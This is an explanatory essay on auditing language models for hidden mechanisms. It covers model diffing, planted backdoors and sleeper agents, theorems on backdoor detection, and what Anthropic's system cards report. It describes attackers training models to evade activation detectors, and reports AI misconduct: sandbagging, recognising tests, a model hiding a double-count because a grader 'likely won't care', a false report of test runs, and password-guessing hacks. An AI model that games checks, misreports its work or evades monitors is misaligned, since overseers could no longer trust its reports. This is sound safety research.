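The penalty also allows the crosscoder to list one shared feature as two separate ones. Suppose the feature has length 1 in both models. The penalty is c × (1 + 1) = 2c for a single latent and c + c = 2c for two latents, one for each model, so it doesn't favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Splitting the feature then takes up two of the allowed latents instead of one, which discourages the split.

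The original crosscoder compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, and classified 3,176 latents as unique to the later version. Most had one of these faults. The revised crosscoder made far fewer such errors, and its new latents included some for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse a request.

Both faults put old features on the list of new ones, which wastes the auditor's time but hides nothing. The list could have a more serious gap if fine-tuning mostly connects existing features in new ways, as several researchers suspect, because a harmful circuit built from old features would add no latent to it. Like any SAE, a crosscoder can also learn a mechanism's features only from text on which the mechanism fires.

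A variant, *stage-wise diffing*, starts with an SAE trained on the earlier model, continues training it on the later model, and tracks which latents change.

Some planted behaviours leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text that included "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

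An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good as one that could only talk to the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying details. This is an exception to the rule that a mechanism has to fire before an auditor can notice it. But the researchers suspect the differences come from training on text that all shares one theme. When they mixed in ordinary text, the differences mostly disappeared.

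Diffing fails if the auditor has no clean earlier model. The mechanism may have arisen in the original training, someone may have tampered with the earlier version, or the developer may not release it.

Haselhorst and colleagues try using a different public model instead, one that the auditor presumes to be clean. They train this *anchor* to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The anchor learns to behave like the suspect model on ordinary text, but its training prompts don't include the trigger, so the two models should differ most on inputs that involve the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and read the prompts on which they differ most.

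One planted backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above harmless ones. Prompts that only came close to triggering it scored 3.7 above, which can be enough to draw an auditor's attention to the subject. Another backdoor scored only 7.0. It required both a user who claimed to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position. The test somewhat favours the method, because the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand. The method would miss any behaviour that the anchor shares.

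### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose that an auditor tests a method on 14 planted mechanisms and finds all 14. If the method's true recall is r, and each find is independent of the others, the probability of this result is r¹⁴. A recall of 0.7 would produce it less than 1 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of r for which the probability is exactly 5 per cent:

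r¹⁴ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.81

The auditor can't rule out that the method misses nearly one mechanism in five. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Planted | Found | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 13 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.81 |
| 59 | 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 299 | 0.99 |

The first row applies to the three saboteurs at Anthropic. No tool in AuditBench came near a perfect score, but the benchmark shows why counting tests is difficult. If a tool found the behaviour in all 56 models and the tests were independent, the bound would be 0.95. But the benchmark has only 14 behaviours, and a tool that finds flattery in one model will probably find it in the other three that have it. If success depended entirely on the behaviour, there would be only 14 independent tests and the bound would be 0.81. Sheshadri and colleagues also used six of the behaviours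 to develop their tools, and counting only the other eight lowers the bound to 0.69.

The bound holds only for mechanisms like those planted, and nobody knows what proportion of the mechanisms that matter in real models are of that kind. If only half are, and nothing is known about the rest, the lower bound on overall recall falls from 0.81 to about 0.40.

Planted mechanisms can be easier to find than the harmful one simply because they fire more often. In the invented audit, the harmful mechanism has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the audit sample. If the auditor tests the same procedure on 14 planted mechanisms that each fire on one token in a million, each would appear about 1,000 times in a billion tokens, and the auditor might find them all. The procedure would still have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding the harmful mechanism if it can only detect mechanisms that fire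 in the sample. To measure recall for mechanisms that rare, the auditor would have to plant equally rare ones, and would then expect to find one or two of the 14.

### Planted and natural mechanisms

Several findings suggest that planted mechanisms are easier to find than natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that show up when the model processes unrelated text, sleeper agents represent their trigger unusually clearly, and some models memorise the examples that made them misbehave. In an auditing game, the auditors also know that there is probably something to find, and roughly what kind of thing. In a real audit they don't know this, so they may stop looking too early.

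Planted mechanisms may be harder to find than natural ones in other respects. The red team in the sandbagging game set out to defeat the auditors, which ordinary training doesn't do. A natural mechanism may also operate more often than a backdoor, so people may notice it in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that decides for itself to sandbag may reason about it in writing, where an auditor can read it, while a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to. But a model that reasons about its strategy could also adapt to attempts to expose it.

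How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects the result. Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, and proposes that researchers check how natural a model's activations look before using that model as a test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. To address this, Anthropic proposes creating laboratory conditions in which deceptive models might arise by themselves, then testing the detectors on those models.

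An attacker who plants a backdoor may know the auditor's methods and design the backdoor to evade them. The sandbagging game's rules barred the red team from training its models against detectors that read activations, though earlier research had shown that such training can work. Haselhorst and colleagues tested such an attack on their own method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The attack couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but they tried only one kind of attack.

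## What has been proved about finding hidden backdoors

Experiments can only cover attacks that somebody has tried, so theorists have asked whether any test could be sure of finding a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test can find, even one with full access to the weights. A paper from May 2026 claims to extend this result to pretrained networks.

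A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem rules out a method that efficiently lists every mechanism in any model and judges each one correctly, because that method would be an efficient test for backdoors. An auditor could refuse to certify any model with unexplained parts, but would then also reject clean models, because no efficient test can tell them apart from backdoored ones.

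Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use statistics to reach a similar conclusion in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take very few different values. A detection method therefore has to assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. They add that detection can still work in specific situations, as published methods have shown.

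### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who can't rule out a backdoor may still recognise its trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, studies this possibility as a game. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 for each input and belong to a class that both players know.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f from the class.
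2. Chance picks one input, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It has to give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with the trigger.

The defender sees the full description of the selected function and its input, and can collect more random inputs with that function's answers. The defender never sees the other function. The defender wins by accepting f with its ordinary input or rejecting f\* with its trigger. If the coin toss selects f\* but the attacker couldn't find one that satisfies the third step, the defender also wins. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

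The attacker's main handicap is that the trigger is chosen at random, after the attacker has chosen f. Without this rule, the defender could not tell a function that has gained an exception from one that has lost one, because either could be the original.

### Why a rarer trigger can be easier to catch

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, if the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each function outputs 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it, moving the cut-off can give any single input either label. With two inputs, no cut-off gives 1 to the lower and 0 to the higher, so the VC dimension is 1.

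An attacker can do little with such a rigid class. With equally likely inputs, a cut-off of 0.5 and a trigger of 0.7, the attacker has to move the cut-off past 0.7 to change the answer at the trigger, which changes the answer for a fifth of all inputs. If ε is 0.01, the attacker can succeed only when the trigger lies within 0.01 of the cut-off, which has a probability of 2 per cent. In a class with a higher VC dimension, the attacker has more freedom to change a few answers and leave the rest alone.

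Christiano and colleagues prove that for a defender with unlimited computing time, the chance of winning depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d multiplied by ε. The best chance that a defender can guarantee against every attacker lies between two limits:

1 − 15dε ≤ best guaranteed chance ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

If either limit falls below one half, it is set to one half. As classes become more flexible, the defender's chance approaches 1 only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d. The table gives the limits for d = 1,000. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that the backdoored function differs from the original on at least one of 100,000 random inputs, if the two differ on the full fraction ε.

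| ε | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of a hit in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% | 1% |

An auditor who searches for the trigger by sampling does worse with every row, while the defender in the game does better. The defender doesn't have to search, because the trigger arrives as the input it must judge. The defender needs a good prediction of the original function's answer to compare with the suspect function's answer.

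For ε of one in a million, the defender in the proof collects a batch of about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function's answers, and uses a learning method to predict the answer on the input being checked. The chance that the batch contains any altered answer is at most 20 per cent. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time (d divided by the size of the batch). The defender repeats this with a few thousand fresh batches and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. The verdict is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time for ordinary inputs and about 2 per cent for triggers, which gives the 98.5 per cent in the table.

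With a smaller ε, the defender can use larger batches before altered answers spoil them, which improves the predictions. The trigger has to be random because the 0.5 per cent is an average over inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one where the prediction fails.

In the invented audit, the harmful mechanism fires on one token in 10¹⁰. If we treat each token with its preceding text as one input, the theorem guarantees that a defender can do better than chance only for classes with a VC dimension below about 330 million. Above a VC dimension of 10 billion, an attacker can prevent any defender from doing better than chance. VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for a large language model.

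### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is practical only for the smallest problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time if ε is small enough. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if such a defender can reach any desired confidence short of certainty.

They prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable, in the standard *PAC* (probably approximately correct) sense, if some polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in it and, with high probability, find a close approximation. The defender uses such an algorithm to make the predictions and takes a vote as before.

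Defence can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues prove this for an artificial class of functions, in a theoretical setting where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Their more natural example is the decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may change fewer than one answer in 10¹⁰. The defender can be 99 per cent confident by rejecting any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more different questions.

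An ordinary input has less than a one in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular leaf more than 16 questions deep. With at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs reach any leaf that deep. All inputs that share a trigger's leaf in both the original and the backdoored tree receive the altered answer. If both leaves were at most 16 questions deep, these inputs would make up at least one in 2³² of all inputs, or more than two in 10¹⁰, which exceeds the attacker's limit. So at least one of the two leaves must be deeper. The trigger is a random input, so its leaf in the original tree is almost never that deep. The deeper leaf is nearly always in the backdoored tree, which the defender sees.

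This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and it needs neither examples nor a list of the tree's other paths. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its answer. Of these results, it most resembles an interpretability audit, and it suggests that an auditor might recognise a rare mechanism when it operates, without having listed it beforehand.

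A rare mechanism can consist entirely of common parts. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although each of its parts receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked for any part in an unusual state would miss the trigger. An auditor has the same difficulty with a harmful circuit made entirely of common features. Rewriting the formula would expose the rare combination, but Christiano and colleagues have no general method for doing this.

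Some classes provably have no efficient defence. The main example is the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits, which includes practically anything a computer can calculate quickly. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

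Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time defender can do barely better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. This holds even if the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. In that case, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because ε is tiny compared with 1/d. The circuit therefore contains enough information to identify the trigger, but extracting that information takes too long.

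### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who wants to use a suspect model safely may not need to detect a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They adapt a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 38 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 17, and asks the program for 38 + 17 and 45 − 17, then for the sum of the two results. The correct answer is still 83, but the program has worked only on questions that look random, so all three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Even if someone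 made the program fail on exactly 38 + 45, the user would hardly ever ask that question.

For a machine-learning model, Goldwasser and colleagues want the cleaned answers to be accurate on average and practically the same whichever suspect model the defender started with. An attacker then gains almost nothing by choosing one accurate model over another. The defender doesn't need access to the weights, but must know something about the true answers the model is meant to predict. The paper gives methods for three cases, all with uniformly distributed inputs.

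If the true answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, the defender can clean the model's answer to one input at a time. The defender queries the model at two points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates from the two answers. Each point on its own looks like a random input, so the model is probably accurate there. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas training a new linear model would take at least roughly n examples. But extrapolating magnifies errors by a factor of about 20n. With 1,000 numbers per input, cleaned answers accurate to within 1 require the suspect model to be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the cleaned answer falls within its error margin. A refined version removes this bias and reduces the growth in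 error, if the noise in the true answers wasn't chosen maliciously.

If the true answers are close to a polynomial of degree d (no longer the VC dimension), the same idea works with d + 1 points on the line. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is roughly 7 × 10¹¹ for n = 1,000 numbers and degree 3, leaving out a constant. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender who has to recover the true polynomial's answer cannot avoid growth of this general kind.

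In the third case, the defender obtains a whole clean model. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, which record whether an odd or even number of inputs in some group are "yes". The method requires the true answers to be close to a function in which every parity has either zero weight or a substantial one. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. Shallow decision trees meet the requirement, but for trees of depth 7 with 128 inputs, the theorem covers only suspect models that are wrong on fewer than about two inputs in a million.

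Some assumption of this kind about the true answers or the inputs is necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that if the inputs can follow any distribution, querying a suspect model is generally no more efficient than training a new one from random examples. They describe their results as preliminary, and nobody has shown that the text a language model predicts belongs to any of their three classes.

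Their assumptions partly reverse those of Christiano and colleagues. In the game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is picked at random, whereas here the attacker does not control the distribution but may choose the input. For the classes they cover, these methods therefore protect against a deliberately chosen trigger, which the game leaves out.

### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

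The impossibility theorems concern attackers who can choose the model's function or weights directly. A model that gets its behaviour from training may be easier to defend against, because anything it learned from examples must be learnable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors whose rule, the test that decides which inputs are triggers, reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. Training cannot install such a rule if it is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples. A training procedure that successfully installs the rule has, in effect, learned it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

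Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers and up to 10,000 triggers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the sequence. The trained models applied it to new sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same amount of data reached 85 to 93 per cent. The other rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn. On new sequences, the models and the defenders scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although the models had memorised many of their training examples.

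The theorem assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide these. In one experiment, an existing search method produced candidate triggers from the model alone, and the defender labelled them by watching how the model responded. This worked nearly as well as correct labels when the trigger was a single string, or two that had to appear together. When the trigger required ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

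In the invented audit, the auditor would probably have no examples before release. After release, collecting 10,000 would take about 100 days, even if somebody recognised every one.

### What the theorems leave open for an audit

What an auditor can establish depends most on who could have shaped the model. If a capable adversary wrote or altered the weights, the auditor can't offer a general certificate that the model has no backdoor. Better interpretability tools won't change that unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. This limit does not apply in the same way to an auditor who has watched the whole training process or can repeat it. Christiano and colleagues note that even in their hardest case, a defender who knew the secret used to build the backdoored circuit could easily recognise the trigger.

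None of the theorems shows that ordinary training produces undetectable mechanisms. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense. Kaneko's theorem doesn't settle this either, because it assumes that the defender's examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, but a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may depend on details of its training that no label specified.

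The positive results don't automatically apply to ordinary training. The game relies on a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception in the first place. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which could detect the part of the network that recognises the absence of training, but they have few examples.

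Some audits can still succeed even when detection is proved impossible for a whole class of models. The theorems show that some models in the class defeat every efficient test, but they don't show that a typical model does. Scanners and probes have found planted backdoors, which is consistent with the theorems because those backdoors left traces that an ideal attacker would have avoided.

With run-time detection, the auditor doesn't need a complete list of the network's features. But a detector must be far more accurate in use than in the game, where half the inputs are triggers. Triggers are much rarer in use, so false alarms would otherwise far outnumber correct ones. A monitor based on reconstruction error would have the same problem.

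## What an audit report can claim

Auditors can't certify that a large language model has no harmful mechanism, but they can make weaker claims that still help a developer decide whether to release the model. They should make clear in the report which claim they are making and what evidence they have for it.

### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Typical wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
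| Presence | The model has this mechanism. | An input on which the mechanism fires, and an intervention that changes the behaviour |
| Search | We looked for these known risks with these methods and found none. | Recall and false alarms on planted examples of the same risks |
| Rate | Harm appears in at most this share of inputs like these. | A representative sample and a judge that recognises harm |
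| Absence | The model has no harmful mechanism. | A complete list with every entry judged correctly, or a proof about every input |

A claim that a mechanism is present doesn't require a complete audit, since one well-studied example is enough. But the auditor has to show more than a latent that fires at the right time, because a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the response. Changing the activations and seeing the behaviour change as predicted is better evidence. Researchers can already do this for many mechanisms.

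A search claim lowers the probability that the model has the risk, by an amount that depends on recall. Suppose the auditor thinks beforehand that there is a 10 per cent chance of a certain kind of backdoor, and suppose the audit never flags a clean model. If the recall is r, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − r) / (0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.9)

| Recall | Probability after a clean result |
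|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.81 | 2.1% |
| 0.40 | 6.3% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% |

An auditor who finds 14 of 14 planted mechanisms can claim a recall of at least 0.81, or only about 0.40 if half of the mechanisms that matter are unlike the planted ones. For the harmful mechanism in the invented audit, recall is at most 0.10, so finding nothing hardly changes the auditor's opinion. Auditors can make search claims about risks that researchers know how to plant. If the report gives no recall figure, a reader can't tell which row of the table applies.

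A rate claim comes from judging the model's outputs, so it needs no list of features. The rule of three assumes that the judge recognises every harmful response. If it recognises only a share q of them, the upper bound for n independent draws rises from 3/n to

p ≤ 3 / (q × n)

If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the upper bound on their rate doubles. Auditors can claim such bounds today, but only for text like the sample and only down to rates of a few in n, where n is the sample size.

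Nobody can support a claim that a large language model lacks a particular mechanism. Complete decompositions and proofs about every input exist only for very small networks. The cryptographic results also rule out any method that is both general and efficient if an adversary could have altered the weights.

Developers don't need an absence claim to decide whether to release a model. In other safety-critical industries, developers write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can combine search claims and rate claims with safeguards that limit the damage from whatever the audit missed.

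### How much reliability to expect

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability can become good enough to reliably detect most of a model's problems. People who share his optimism often reason that a deceptive model can easily tell its testers what they want to hear, while disguising its internal computation would be much harder. Reliable detection of most problems is a search claim with high recall. It doesn't require a complete list, so it could be attainable even if nobody can certify that a list is complete.

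Nobody can check what share of a natural model's problems a tool finds (its recall), because nobody knows which problems natural models have. Results on planted mechanisms are mixed. Simple probes detected sleeper agents almost perfectly, but tools that read or changed activations made the AuditBench agent slightly worse on the hardest models.

Nanda argued in May 2025 that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people, unless research changes fundamentally. He roughly defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and had once believed that interpretability could achieve this. Nanda worries mainly about what the tools miss, whereas Segerie objects that danger doesn't show in single features. Sparse autoencoders leave errors, and researchers have no known answer to check an explanation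 against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure, and a capable model might learn to make its computation unreadable. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure. He thinks auditors can learn a lot from finding signs of deception but little from finding none.

He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of harmful models and interpretability misses half. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 10 per cent. If interpretability catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, the combined miss rate stays at 20 per cent. An inaccurate tool can therefore be valuable if it catches models that the other tests miss.

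One reply to Nanda is that auditors may not need to understand the whole model. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deceptive circuit hidden there. This would avoid the problem of proving a negative, but current decompositions aren't accurate enough. Even the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicted text much worse when only its important subcomponents were running. The method would also keep any harmful circuit made from parts that the auditors had mislabelled. Nanda allows that large numbers of AI researchers might one day change the situation, for example by inspecting every latent in detail.

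Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned to narrower goals. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, and that he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team then began testing SAEs on tasks with a measurable result. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, but linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour) did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

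The team now starts with a safety goal, such as stopping a model from recognising tests, and chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the goal that researchers can study on existing models. Researchers explore for about two weeks, then look for a proxy task to check whether they have found something true and useful. Nanda thinks the older aim of reverse-engineering a whole model to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow a route to safety.

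Researchers can only design a proxy task for a danger they have thought of, whereas enumerative safety was supposed to cover dangers nobody had thought of. SAEs may still help, since they are good at suggesting unexpected explanations. But these suggestions come with no estimate of what they miss, so this approach can support presence claims and search claims but not absence claims.

Researchers who still aim for a full decomposition can argue that the early lists were poor because they used poor units, and point to the stable list of subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found. So far that result comes from one small model, and a backdoor can go unnoticed even when the list is stable. Nanda's approach is more useful for an audit due before next month's release, but that doesn't show that the longer project of full decomposition will fail.

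### What Anthropic has inspected inside its models

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Since September 2025, Anthropic's cards have included inspections of models' internals, and they show which claims such inspections can support in practice.

Nanda describes an early case from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference as the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. This supports a presence claim fairly well, because the researchers intervened on the activations and the behaviour changed. Nanda points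 out that the years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

The tools changed over the following year. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), and calls these methods practical tools for investigating behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, and used gradients to find the latents that mattered causally. Some latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

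By the summer, Anthropic was using a tool that doesn't produce a dictionary at all. A *natural language autoencoder* takes the model's activation at one token and produces a short description of it in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describe the same procedure:

1. Anthropic's monitoring flags transcripts in which the model's behaviour looks concerning.
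2. An investigator based on Claude reads each transcript along with the descriptions of the activations, and looks for places where they conflict with what the model wrote or go beyond it.
3. Claude sorts the findings into groups, which people then review.

In one Opus 5 transcript, an expense audit, a single receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count the receipt twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

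In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no way to run code in that session. The transcript alone shows that the report was false, but the descriptions suggest that the model also represented it as invented, which helps an auditor distinguish a lie from a mistake.

These findings support claims that a pattern is present, but only tentatively, because a description may be wrong and Anthropic doesn't report testing it with an intervention in these examples. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns found in Mythos 5.1 indicates a significant misalignment concern. That conclusion covers only what the investigator found, and the procedure gives much less information about anything it didn't find.

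With no dictionary, coverage depends on which transcripts the investigator reads. The investigator would never see a mechanism that inserts subtle faults into code if the monitoring didn't detect the faults. All the activations for both models also came from earlier snapshots, so the audit would miss anything the models learned later in training. Anthropic states both conditions. But the two sections on internals don't report recall on planted mechanisms, so a reader can't tell how much evidence a clean result provides.

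Reading a model's activations is most useful where behavioural tests have a known weakness. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic prints the institute's findings word for word. In one test, the institute started Opus 5 partway through a transcript in which the model was already committing sabotage. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1 per cent), compared with 13.6 per cent for Mythos 5. If the samples are independent, the true rate for Opus 5 could be as high as about 0.4 per cent.

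The institute also found that Opus 5 could tell its tests from real use when asked, and that models may act on such knowledge without saying so. Anthropic's tool has revealed cases in which a model's activations suggested awareness of a test that its answers never mentioned. In one, Mythos 5.1 behaved well over many simulated months of supporting a lonely user, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a graded exercise. An auditor who read only the conversation would have less reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way with a real user.

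### How the cards describe their coverage

The institute's findings end with a good example of a coverage statement, one that readers can't mistake for a general assurance about Opus 5. The institute describes its testing as having "limited scenario coverage within the research sabotage setting" and adds that it didn't test for other kinds of risk.

Anthropic also acknowledges the limits of its main test of behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, and another model scored the results. Anthropic writes that "full coverage is impossible" and lists seven blind spots, including very long tasks, several models working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its test environment. Three weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic announced broader tests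 with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and added that the testing "still has limits".

Some results in the cards are close to rate claims. To check whether Mythos 5.1 had deliberately underperformed on tests of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic examined 500 randomly chosen test transcripts from a version of the model without safeguards. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.6 per cent of such transcripts contain sandbagging that the grader would recognise. The models in the UK sandbagging game imitated the mistakes of a weaker model, and a grader that reads transcripts might miss that too.

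The September card also records a failure of Anthropic's own checks, though of training tasks rather than a model's internals. Some of the tasks that trained Mythos 5.1 to use a computer began at a login screen but didn't supply a password, so they rewarded the model for guessing one or bypassing the login. In a follow-up test, every released Claude model tried to guess passwords in every run. About half of the computer-use training environments rewarded such hacks or made them possible.

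Anthropic gives two reasons why its checks missed this. It had tested new environments with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and it hadn't rechecked old environments after improving the checks. Both faults could occur in an interpretability audit. If a weaker model labels a stronger model's latents, it may not recognise a strategy the stronger model uses. An auditor should also repeat old audits when the tools improve.

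### Statements about overall risk

Anthropic also publishes ratings of overall risk, which combine audits with other evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Taken on its own, the first half is an absence claim.

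Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) instead states its main claims in terms of likelihood and expected harm. It rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This distinction fits the evidence that audits can provide. A pervasive tendency would show up in many samples, so a clean result is strong evidence against it, but a mechanism that is active only in a rare context may never appear in a sample.

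Four arguments support rating pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Taken separately, two of them support a rating of "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger rating than any one of them, but only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. Two of the four, experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones, probably share some blind spots.

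Good test results don't always lead to a better risk rating. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated test of behaviour, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, whereas the July card for Opus 5 rated it very low. Anthropic had already made the same change for Mythos 5.1, and attributes it to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that made the company less sure how much its tests could show.

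A reader also has to check what each outside evaluator examined. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 lists METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, among those who tested the model before release. METR (2026) says it studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and that it didn't try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Without that disclaimer, a reader might have counted METR's work as a second alignment audit.

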